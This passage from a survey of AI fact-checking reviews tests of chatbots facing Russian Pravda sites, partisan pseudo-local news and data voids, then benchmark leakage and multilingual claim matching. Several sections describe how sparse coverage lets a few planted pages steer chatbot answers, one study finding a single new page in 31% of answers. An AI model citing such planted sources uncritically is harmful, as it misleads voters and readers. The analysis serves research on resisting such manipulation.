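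Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the disinformation. The effect of thin coverage is clearer in the chatbots' links to Pravda sites, which appeared in 34 answers, nearly all from Copilot. All 34 were responses to the specific questions, 20 to the researchers' own and 14 to NewsGuard's. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information.

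Most answers that linked to Pravda cast doubt on the claim, and only four used the link to support it. A lack of reliable coverage therefore changed the chatbots' citations much more than their conclusions. But about a third of the other 30 answers presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports, which gives an invented story some credibility.

NewsGuard reported a far higher figure in March 2025, finding that chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues criticise that report for not publishing all its questions and for including in the 33% some answers that identified the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard also includes questions from people trying to produce propaganda, so its error rates are not estimates of what ordinary users see.

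### Foreign propaganda in 2026

A newer test by NewsGuard and the American public broadcaster NPR gives the best evidence that current chatbots can handle recent falsehoods. It used 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story. One leading question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", although Russia had shelled it. In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

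Huo reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time on average. To count as a debunking, an answer had to begin by correcting the premise or giving an accurate yes or no, analyse the story or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. An answer that affirmed the story and added a warning several paragraphs later did not count.

NPR also compared the tools with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they addressed.

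These results suggest that the chatbots don't depend heavily on old fact-checks, because the stories were too recent to have a long record of debunking. Ordinary journalism can also supply a lot of evidence, as it did for the same-day news questions that Suzgun and colleagues asked.

But all 15 stories came from NewsGuard's catalogue, and its researchers had written a fact-check report on each. The test left out falsehoods that no professional had noticed, so it did not show how well the chatbots would have done without human debunking. NPR collected the links in the answers, so it could count how many of the successful answers cited a fact-check.

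Source quality still seemed to matter, since Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some answers marked as failures contained useful context and links.

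### Partisan sites in place of local news

The archive probably has a gap in local politics, because fact-checkers concentrate on famous national politicians. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with election questions involving 12 partisan websites that resemble local newspapers. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

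The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers. NewsGuard built the test around these sites, so the overall rate does not estimate how often they appear in answers to ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

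Six of the sites leaned left and six leaned right, but the left-leaning ones appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period. A chatbot with no political preference could therefore cite one side more because it had published more on subjects with little other coverage.

NPR found something similar when it asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives. The chatbot cited, in 19 answers, about half of those tested, a network of supposed local news sites that promoted Democratic candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the most detailed published plan, and linked to a site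 called the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

An answer like this can mislead even if every statement in it is true. McCann may well have had a detailed plan, but nobody could tell from a site that covered only him whether his opponents had one too. The bias comes from the choice of what to publish, as it does when fact-checkers examine one politician and ignore another, but here someone made that choice in order to win an election.

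Very little material may be enough to influence a chatbot's answer. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a single new page appeared in 31% of chatbots' answers on subjects with little other coverage.

Chatbots could decline to answer when they find only weak sources, but they now decline less often. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, as more of them began searching the web. Chatbots could also filter their sources better. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT had cited.

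## Benchmarks with later evidence removed

A benchmark can test a verifier on thousands of old claims by giving it only evidence that predates each claim. This shows how the verifier might perform before anyone has published an answer, without the wait for new fact-checks that Full Fact's trial required.

The main difficulty with these benchmarks is keeping later information out. Lu and Setiawan give an example in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*. In April 2020 Facebook was removing posts that called COVID-19 man-made, but in May 2021 it allowed them again because the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention. A model that judges the 2020 claim using articles from 2021 has information that no fact-checker had at the time. This is evidence leakage, where the model can see or remember an answer that did not exist when the claim was made. It makes a verifier look better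 at handling new claims than it is.

### Answers hidden in older datasets

In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) measured how common leakage was in MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google search results. They checked 16,244 false or misleading claims with a program that flagged search results if they came from fact-checking sites or contained telltale phrases. It found leaked evidence for 69.7% of the claims. They then read the results for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32, so the true share was probably above three quarters.

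Blocking fact-checking sites would not have kept the verdicts from leaking, because other sites repeat them. The verdict on a false story about country singer Merle Haggard's will leaked through a Pinterest post.

Glockner and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the claims and search results. It gave the correct rating for 59% of the claims with leaked evidence and 26% of the others. It did almost as well when they showed it only the search results. Like the models that received PolitiFact summaries, it could succeed by finding the verdict in the search results.

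Verification is harder without leaked evidence, because the evidence against a false claim often does not exist until a fact-checker produces it. For example, one false claim held that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before the fact-check, nobody had a reason to write that making the vaccines would not kill sharks. PolitiFact refuted the claim by showing that it rested on the mistaken belief that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

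Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims. In only 20 cases did the fact-checkers rely on evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49, they traced the claim to its source and showed that the source was unreliable or did not support it. A verifier that searches only for pages about the claim itself would often miss this evidence about the source, or fail to recognize its relevance.

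### Two cleaner benchmarks

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a benchmark that avoids most leaks. Its 4,568 claims come from 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, an annotator read the fact-check, broke its reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages. Annotators could use pages that the fact-check linked to, but not the fact-check itself, and their search tool showed only pages from before the claim. Another annotator, who had not seen the fact-check, then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers dropped the claim if the verdicts still differed.

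Some leaks remained. Annotators who could not find a claim's date used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later, and Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong. In one part of the benchmark, about 6% of the answers came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (Venktesh V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) presents QuanTemp++, which covers about 15,000 claims that involve numbers or dates. To build it, the researchers blocked more than 150 fact-checking sites and limited every search to pages from before the claim.

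Both benchmarks still benefit from fact-checkers' work. The AVeriTeC annotators followed the fact-checker's reasoning when writing their questions, and for QuanTemp++ a language model wrote the search queries after reading the fact-checker's explanation of the verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that, for 20 AVeriTeC claims, searches using the claim and their own system's questions found useful evidence for only 9. They estimated that the annotators' questions would have found it for 16. A verifier working on a claim that no one has checked has no fact-check to guide its questions, so it may find worse evidence than these benchmarks contain.

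### Removing pages published after the claim

Neither benchmark gives a publication date for every page, so Lu and Setiawan recovered the dates themselves. For AVeriTeC, they opened each page, or its Internet Archive copy if that failed. They looked for a date in the web address, then in the page's publication data, then in less reliable tags. If they found none, they used the time the archive saved its copy. A copy saved before the claim proves that the page already existed, but a page whose copy was saved later could still predate the claim.

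They then asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, whether each of 2,513 AVeriTeC claims was true or false. In the point-in-time test, the model received up to five pieces of evidence shown to have existed on the date of the claim. In the other test, the evidence could have any date. Accuracy was 78.2% with point-in-time evidence and 84.4% with evidence of any date.

| AVeriTeC claims | Number | Point-in-time evidence | Evidence of any date | Gap in points |
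|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence that could be dated | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

The model had no evidence for the first group of claims in the point-in-time test, but it had evidence for the second group in both tests. Lu and Setiawan treat the second group's 3.1-point gap as the most that hindsight could explain. But that limit applies only to this group, which makes up 46% of the claims and contributes about 1.4 points to the overall gap. The extra evidence for the first group could have been later pages or old pages that nobody could date. Only 8% of all the evidence the model saw in the any-date test had a reliable date after the claim, while about 60% had no date that could show whether it came before or after.

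The researchers had excluded evidence that came from fact-checking sites before both tests. The gap therefore measures the value of other evidence, such as later news reports, not how much a fact-check would have helped. Without any evidence, the model was right 75.3% of the time, so evidence that certainly existed when the claim was made added only about 3 percentage points.

On QuanTemp++, accuracy was practically the same in both tests. The benchmark was built using searches limited by date, so there was little later evidence to remove. For 70% of the claims, the model received the same top evidence both times. This is a good sign for the benchmark, but it does not show that hindsight makes no difference to numerical claims.

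### Outcomes remembered from training

Removing later pages does not remove what a model learned in training. To test for this, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, then again with placeholders replacing names, places and dates. For example, the model rated the claim that Russia had developed a new COVID-19 vaccine as certainly true. When placeholders replaced "Russia" and "COVID-19", it rated the claim as certainly false.

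Hiding the names cut the share of true claims that the model correctly labelled from 42% to 13%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because 68% of the claims were false and the model called almost everything false once the names were hidden. It got about 238 more true claims wrong and about 158 more false claims right, a net loss of 80. A program that called every claim false would have scored 67.9%. Because fact-checkers rarely rate claims true, any benchmark built from their archives can hide this kind of failure unless researchers report results for true and false claims separately.

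Hiding names also makes a claim harder to judge for reasons unrelated to memory. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims. It called more claims true when the names were hidden, the opposite of the earlier result. Hiding the names also lowered Qwen's confidence about three times as much for true claims as for false ones, while GPT-2-XL's confidence changed about equally for both.

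These results are good evidence that Qwen had memorized how some stories turned out. But GPT-2-XL is an imperfect comparison because it is much weaker, and it might not have made good use of the names even if the outcomes had been in its training data. The test also can't show whether Qwen learned the outcomes from fact-checks or from ordinary news, which covered Russia's vaccine widely.

Using only recent claims does not fully solve the problem. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could judge some claims from memory even though the fact-checks appeared after their training ended, because the claims concerned past events or established policies. This is a strength for a verifier in daily use, since knowing an established policy helps it judge a new claim about that policy whether or not anyone has checked the claim.

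### Missing evidence or poor judgement?

A verifier can fail because it doesn't find the evidence or because it misjudges what it finds. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova and colleagues compared the results of a simple keyword search with the passages that a benchmark's annotators had selected. On four benchmarks, using the annotators' passages raised the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models by 14 to 22 percentage points. The researchers concluded that retrieval was the main bottleneck.

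They also tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It judged 51 correctly with no evidence, 24 with the keyword search results and 55 with ideal evidence, so bad search results were far worse than none. Letting the model request a second search raised its score only from 24 to 30. Current chatbots use better search than this, so the drop probably overstates how much search results would hurt them. Ideal evidence improved on no evidence by four claims, or about six percentage points, which is little more than the roughly five points that the researchers think doubtful labels alone could explain.

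Ideal evidence is also unrealistic for a new claim. In AVeriTeC, it consists of answers that annotators wrote after reading the fact-check, and these answers can paraphrase the fact-checker's conclusion. Part of the 14 to 16 points that the Llama models gained on this benchmark may therefore come from a fact-checker's work.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence through each step of a verifier built on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5. They used 100 claims from AVeriTeC and 193 from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two benchmarks of claims that people wrote to be checked against Wikipedia. At first, the system searched small collections that contained only the annotators' evidence, so it was almost certain to find what it needed.

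It still gave wrong answers for 78 of the 293 claims. The annotators had recorded evidence for 62 of these, and the model had all of that evidence for 56. Its most common mistake was to answer "not enough information" for claims that the annotators had marked true or false. It did this for 34 claims, and it had complete evidence for 33 of them.

The model abstained in 15 of these 33 cases. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but the system's safety rules overturned it. One rule required extra proof for claims about what someone had said. The program wrongly applied it to the claim that 35% of Nigerian revenue "goes to states" because it parsed "states" as a verb. A developer who saw only the final answers might have blamed this error on the model or the search.

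Some of the model's abstentions involved the detective work that Glockner and colleagues described. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators considered this enough to call the claim false, but the model's stated reason for abstaining was that the evidence did not address the event itself.

The researchers then replaced the small collections with all of Wikipedia and, for AVeriTeC, large archives of web pages. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The search clearly contributed to the drop on AVeriTeC, where the archives contained every page the annotators had cited for only 39 claims, and the model received all the cited pages for only 6.

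The Wikipedia results are more worrying for unchecked claims. The system made no more mistakes than before on claims that had evidence. Nearly all the loss came from the 65 claims for which annotators had found too little evidence to decide. The system correctly abstained on 49 of these with the small collections but on only 14 with all of Wikipedia to search, and it nearly always gave a firm verdict on the rest. The researchers did not check whether evidence the annotators had missed could justify some of these verdicts. If it could not, a large supply of loosely related text makes a verifier less likely to abstain when the answer is missing.

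An agent that chose its own searches used 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of about one, but the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error. All of these results come from one small model, tested on claims that the researchers had also used while developing the system. However, they also gave the same evidence to nine other models, with up to 122 billion parameters, and all nine abstained on some claims that annotators had marked true or false.

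The AVeriTeC results from the three studies give a rough idea of how much of a verifier's weakness comes from missing evidence:

| Model | Evidence at first | Better evidence | Error rate | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | Any date, no fact-checking sites | 25% → 16% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | Ideal | 19% → 13% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Keyword search | Ideal | 62% → 13% | 79% |
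| Qwen 3.5 9B | Large web archive | Annotators' answers | 64% → 35% | 45% |

Better evidence removed between a third and a half of the errors, except in the case where poor search results misled Claude. The other errors remained because the model misjudged the evidence, the safety rules interfered or the benchmark's label was doubtful. The figures for models that started with no evidence probably understate how much evidence matters for new claims, because most AVeriTeC claims date from 2021 or earlier and these models could often rely on memory.

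### Claims that no fact-checker chose

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested models on claims that did not come from fact-checkers. They had GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, write 92 news stories that each contained something false, such as the wrong date for a tennis final or a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They then extracted 1,337 separate claims and checked them by hand.

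The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on the 697 claims from its own stories.

| GPT-4o's answer | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 50% | 71% |
| Wrong verdict | 5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 45% | 16% |

Search helped overall, but it also made the model give verdicts too often. The error rate among its verdicts rose from about 9% to 16%. The search found nothing for 114 claims, yet the model gave a verdict on 74 of them. It got 64 of those right, probably because it treated the lack of results as a sign that the claim was false, as Yao and colleagues suggest. This usually produced the right verdict because three quarters of the claims were false.

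With search, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 24 of the 165 true claims, compared with 4 without it. Search could cause more of these errors in ordinary speech, where far more statements are true than in these invented stories.

Without search, GPT-4o failed to give a correct and properly reasoned verdict on 80% of the claims from local stories, compared with 39% of those from national and international ones. Yao and colleagues think the gap exists because models are trained on much more text about national events. Fact-checkers' choices are an unlikely cause, since the stories were newly invented. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

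Invented stories are still a poor substitute for real claims that nobody checks. AVeriTeC and QuanTemp++ take all their claims from published fact-checks. The other benchmarks use claims that people wrote for them, or claims about climate change from the web and social media. None of these benchmarks uses a random sample of public claims that fact-checkers did not check.

Accuracy on those claims could be higher or lower than on the benchmarks. A verifier may do worse on obscure claims, which leave less evidence, but better on the easily confirmed statements that fact-checkers skip. To find out, researchers would need to draw a random sample of public claims, check each one themselves, and test the models before publishing the answers. This would be slow, since AVeriTeC needed up to five annotators per claim even with a finished fact-check to follow.

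## Fact-checking in many languages

Most of the tests described so far used claims in English, the language with the most fact-checks. People will also ask AI verifiers about claims in Urdu, Burmese and Serbian. If nobody has checked a claim in the user's language, a verifier may still find a fact-check in another language, provided it can match the claim across the two languages.

### Where the fact-checks are

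The projects in the 2026 Duke census publish in 70 languages, but a few languages dominate. In an earlier edition of the census, *Fact-checkers extend their global reach with 391 outlets, but growth has slowed*, Stencel and Ryan (2022) counted 378 operating sites. At least 166 of them published in English, 55 in Spanish, 36 in French, 14 in Arabic and 11 in Hindi.

The number of fact-checking projects also varies by region. Ryan counted 139 in Europe at the end of 2024 and 66 or 67 in Africa, which has about twice as many people. Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas each lost a few projects in 2025, although Ryan also recorded new ones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan.

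A country without fact-checkers can still have fact-checks in its language. The Duke Reporters' Lab (2023) found no fact-checking site in 15 of the 31 countries with the worst conditions for journalists, including Russia, Vietnam and Yemen. But organisations elsewhere publish in Russian and Arabic, and the site Fact-Nameh reports on Iran from Canada.

The 61,514 fact-checked claims that Saju and colleagues collected give a rough idea of the resulting archive:

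| Language | Claims | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23,215 | 38% |
| Portuguese | 8,371 | 14% |
| Spanish | 3,497 | 6% |
| German | 2,294 | 4% |
| Hindi | 1,918 | 3% |
| Arabic | 1,857 | 3% |
| Dutch | 1,043 | 2% |
| Bengali | 774 | 1% |
| Khmer | 118 | 0.2% |

Bengali has many times more speakers than Dutch but fewer claims in the collection. Portuguese has more claims than Spanish despite having fewer speakers, so the number of speakers does not determine coverage.

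Some of the gaps come from how researchers gather fact-checks. Collections like this one rely heavily on ClaimReview markup, which many organisations don't use. Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, found 54,150 fact-checks in Google's ClaimReview data but 262,439 when they also copied them directly from fact-checkers' websites. A language may therefore have more fact-checks than these collections show, although a verifier that searches only the marked-up articles would miss them too.

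The International Fact-Checking Network found that 60.6% of fact-checking organisations published in more than one language in 2025, up from 52.5% a year earlier. More than half used AI to translate, but 36.5% named poor support for languages other than English as an obstacle to using AI tools.

### Finding a fact-check in another language

Claim matching across languages usually starts with the vectors that Full Fact's tool uses to compare English sentences. A multilingual model learns to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so that "Vaccines cause cancer" ends up close to "Les vaccins provoquent le cancer". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

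similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors a and b point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program calculates it for the new claim and every fact-check in the archive, then ranks the fact-checks by similarity. A language model would be far too slow to read the whole archive, but it can read the first few results and judge whether any of them actually deals with the claim.

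Developers can also translate everything into English first and use a model built for English. *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on MultiClaim, a dataset of 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages and 28,092 social media posts in 27 languages. Professional fact-checkers had already linked each post to at least one fact-check, so the researchers could measure how often a program ranked a correct one in its top ten.

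| Method | Post and fact-check in the same language | In different languages |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, original texts | 62% | 6% |
| Shared words, English translations | 78% | 39% |
| Best multilingual vectors, original texts | 70% | 22% |
| Best English vectors, English translations | 83% | 56% |

Translation more than doubled the success rate across languages. The difference between the two columns overstates the difficulty of searching across languages, because the program searched only one language's fact-checks for the first column and the whole archive for the second. The vector models are also several years old.

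Translating a post can remove information needed to match it to the right fact-check. One Bengali post in the dataset said that educational institutions would reopen on 18 January. In English, this could refer to any country, but the original language suggests Bangladesh. A program that ignores the original language could match the post to an accurate fact-check about schools somewhere else.

MultiClaim also shows how much fact-checking in some languages depends on English. It includes 378 posts in Urdu but no Urdu fact-checks, and nearly all the fact-checks linked to those posts are in English. A second version, *MultiClaim Dataset v2* (2025), more than doubled the collection to 435,000 fact-checked claims and 89,000 posts. Tests built on it still favour languages with plenty of data. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (2025) covered 283 combinations of languages,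 more than any earlier test, but included only languages with at least 180 posts.

### Is English really easier?

In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues tested the last step, in which a language model judges whether a fact-check is relevant. They used 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checked claims. In half the pairs, which covered 20 languages, the post and claim were in the same language, and in the other half they were in different languages. Only 16% of the pairs were real matches.

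They gave the pairs to six open models: two sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 3. Some prompts contained only a question, while others added a description of the task, ten worked examples or a request to reason step by step. The researchers wrote each prompt in English and translated it so they could also test the models with instructions in the language of the post or the claim.

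The table gives the six models' average macro F1 with English instructions.

| Prompt | Same-language pairs | Mixed-language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Task description | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Task description and ten examples | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Better prompts raised the scores but left a gap of 0.04 to 0.08 between same-language and mixed-language pairs. The strongest combination, the larger Qwen3 model with step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.85 on same-language pairs and 0.78 on mixed ones.

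Vykopal and colleagues conclude that most models do best in English, but most of their evidence concerns the language of the instructions. When the prompt contained only a question, translating it out of English lowered the scores of every model except the larger Gemma. The largest drop was 0.44, for the larger Qwen3 model in Burmese. Adding a task description reduced that drop to 0.10. With the description, translated instructions did slightly better than English ones across all models and languages combined. Letting the smaller Qwen3 model reason before answering reduced its average loss on the question-only prompt from 0.06 to 0.025.

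This kind of language bias is fairly easy to avoid, because the developer of a verifier normally writes its instructions and can keep them in English whatever language the user speaks.

The language of the claims matters more, because nobody can choose it. The researchers' detailed results allow a comparison of the 20 languages when the instructions were always in English. These are some of the averages over all six models and four prompts:

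| Language of the post and claim | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.76 |
| Hindi | 0.74 |
| English | 0.71 |
| Spanish | 0.69 |
| Burmese | 0.67 |
| German | 0.64 |
| Polish | 0.58 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 0.56 |

English came sixth. German, which has an enormous amount of text online, came below Burmese, so a shortage of training text cannot explain the ranking. More likely, some languages had easier pairs than others. The share of pairs that match may also differ between languages, which affects macro F1. Some of the samples are also small. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), which introduced the dataset, lists 2,651 fact-checked claims in English but only 118 claims and 40 posts in Bulgarian.

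### Fact-checks that keep coming up

Vykopal and colleagues also looked for fact-checks that a vector search returns too often. They used two vector models to search for matches to posts from 1,239 MultiClaim pairs. The better model ranked a correct fact-check first for 38.8% of the posts and in the top 20 for 88.5%.

The entry returned most often was a fragment of web code, apparently included in the collection by mistake. It ranked first for 12 posts and in the top 20 for 159, about one search in eight. A Google Drive link ranked first for five posts. Among actual claims, one about a new Australian law ranked first most often, but only six times. Some of those six results may have been correct, since several posts can repeat the same claim.

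The evidence that popular topics crowd out others is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers sorted the retrieved claims into 30 topics, the largest of which were COVID-19 (170 claims) and Ukraine (139). The other topics in the top ten were not much smaller, and included Nigeria and Kenya (118), bushfires in Australia (110), and Beirut and Palestine (106). The researchers did not compare these numbers with how many of the posts were about each topic. If 14% of the posts were about COVID-19, even a perfect search would return many fact-checks about it.

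When fact-checkers cover a topic heavily, the right fact-check for a post can be harder to find. Pikuliak and colleagues found that every method performed worse on posts from early 2020 onwards, largely because of the pandemic. A method has to pick out the right article on a particular vaccine rumour from many similar ones, whereas a rarely checked subject may have only one plausible match.

A language model can fix some of these errors by rejecting irrelevant results. When Vykopal and colleagues added this step, Qwen3 8B raised the share of posts with a correct first result from 38.8% to 63.1%. Gemma 3 12B raised it to only 42.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B made almost no difference. The filter can't recover a fact-check that the vector search missed, which happened for more than a tenth of the posts even when the search returned 20 results.

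### Verdicts without a search

A model can also judge a claim from what it learned in training, without any matching. Saju and colleagues asked five models to label every claim in their collection "true", "false" or "no verdict". They counted every rating from "false" to "partly false" as false. Their accuracy figures exclude claims on which a model gave no verdict, so the last column of the table combines accuracy with how often the model gave a verdict.

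| Model | Accuracy of its verdicts | No verdict | Correct verdicts as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 17% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 10% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 26% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53% | 37% | 34% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate when it answered, but it declined so often that it gave correct verdicts on fewer claims than the much weaker GPT-3.5. The models' rates of declining also varied between languages.

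Saju and colleagues analysed the errors in detail only for GPT-3.5. It was wrong on 46% of Arabic claims, 41.9% of Polish claims and 49.9% of Serbian claims, the last no better than chance. The error rate was only 17.1% for German and 12.5% for Dutch. Across topics, the rate ranged from 21.9% for health and pandemics to 37.1% for the economy and environment. The model made about twice as many errors on claims stated as facts as on claims expressed as opinions.

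The languages with the most errors were not those with the fewest fact-checks. Arabic and Polish each had over 1,600 claims in the collection, compared with 1,043 for Dutch. Fact-checkers' habits may explain part of the difference in errors between languages. If one country's fact-checkers mostly examine politicians' statistics and another's mostly debunk viral hoaxes, the second country's claims will be easier to judge. The researchers tried to account for this by including several features of the claims in a regression. The odds of a correct verdict in Arabic were still only 0.43 times those in English, but a few broad features cannot capture everything that makes a claim hard to judge.

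The models did not seem to depend on having seen each fact-check in training. Among the claims it judged, GPT-4o was right on 80% of those from after its training data ended and 73% of earlier ones. But it might have learned from similar, older fact-checks, and the later claims may have included more obvious falsehoods. On a newer set of claims that explicitly referred to recent events, GPT-4o gave a verdict on fewer than half, and 83.5% of those verdicts were right.

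### Confidence across languages and regions

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) paid more attention to when models decline to give a verdict. They selected 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 organisations had rated clearly true or clearly false, and tested nine models on them without search. To imitate ordinary users, they followed each claim with a short question in the same language, such as "Is this true?" Human annotators counted an answer as a verdict only if it was unequivocal, so "probably false" counted as an abstention.

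The researchers separated two measures that a single accuracy figure would mix together:

selective accuracy = correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts

certainty rate = all verdicts ÷ all claims

On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a verdict only 27% of the time, and 81% of those verdicts were right. The small Llama 2 7B gave a verdict 82% of the time, and 63% of those were right. Of all the claims, then, GPT-4 was right on about 22% and wrong on 5%, while Llama was right on about 52% and wrong on 30%.

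The differences between languages were smaller than those between models. Qazi and colleagues compared the four languages with the most claims: English, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi. Selective accuracy was up to 4.3% lower for Portuguese and Hindi than for English. The certainty rate fell more consistently, especially among the smaller models. All four languages have relatively plentiful text and fact-checks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the other 43.

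The region a claim was about made a larger difference. The researchers drew 1,000 claims about the Global North and 1,000 about the Global South, each set split equally between true and false claims. In five of the models, selective accuracy was 6.2% to 12.1% lower for the South. GPT-4o's decline of 3.9% could have been due to chance. But the certainty rates of GPT-4o and several other large models fell by 22% to 28%, while the rate for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, fell by only 12.4%.

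This comparison is more convincing than a list of error rates by language because it balances true and false claims. It still can't separate the effect of language from the effect of what a model knows about a place, since claims about the Global South are more often in languages other than English. Comparing only English claims, about Nigeria and Canada for example, would show how much of the gap comes from the model's knowledge of each place.

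### Training models to close the gap

*Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking*, from Hong Kong Baptist University, tested ways to reduce these differences, using 4,500 claims in nine languages from six language families. The researchers measured how well models followed instructions, classified claims, produced evidence and scored check-worthiness. They summarised the inequality between languages with statistics that economists use for incomes, including the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language scores the same and rises as the scores diverge.

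The researchers reduced the inequality by telling the model to keep to a narrowly defined role. Separately, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further on examples of the task), which reduced the inequality more strongly and consistently.

If fine-tuning can narrow a gap between languages, at least part of that gap must come from the model, because fine-tuning does not create new fact-checks. A Gini coefficient also falls if results for the best-served languages get worse, but here fine-tuning improved results across languages.

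The work appeared in January 2026, but most of the evidence on languages still comes from older systems. Saju et al. and Qazi et al. tested models that are now several generations old, and newer ones are probably better in most languages. Hyben et al. tested slightly newer models, such as GPT-4.1, on check-worthiness, and the results were still uneven.

### Three causes of a language gap

A verifier may serve speakers of a language badly because there are few fact-checks of the claims they encounter, because it fails to find the fact-checks that exist, or because it has trouble understanding the language. For a verifier that relies on the archive, the three causes multiply:

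share of claims answered correctly = share with a fact-check in any language × share of those found × share of those judged correctly

In one hypothetical language, 40% of claims have a fact-check somewhere, the search finds 80% of these, and the model correctly uses 90% of those found. The verifier then answers 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 29% of claims correctly from the archive. In a second hypothetical language, the figures are 20%, 50% and 80%, so it answers 8% correctly. If developers made the search and the model work as well as in the first language, this would rise to 14%, and only more fact-checks could close the rest of the gap.

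Only the shortage of fact-checks comes directly from fact-checkers' choices. A verifier that is worse at matching claims or processing text in some languages would perform unequally even if fact-checkers had covered every language equally well.

The available experiments each isolate part of this chain at best:

| Work | What the model or program had to do | What a gap between languages can reveal |
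|---|---|---|
| Pikuliak and colleagues | Find a fact-check known to exist | Poor matching |
| Vykopal and colleagues, relevance test | Judge a fact-check it was given | Weak language ability, or harder pairs |
| Saju and colleagues | Judge a claim from memory | Weak language ability, gaps in training data, or harder claims |
| Qazi and colleagues | Judge a claim from memory | The same, with fewer differences in difficulty between regions |
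| Hong Kong Baptist University | Perform several tasks before and after extra training | Whether training can reduce the gap |

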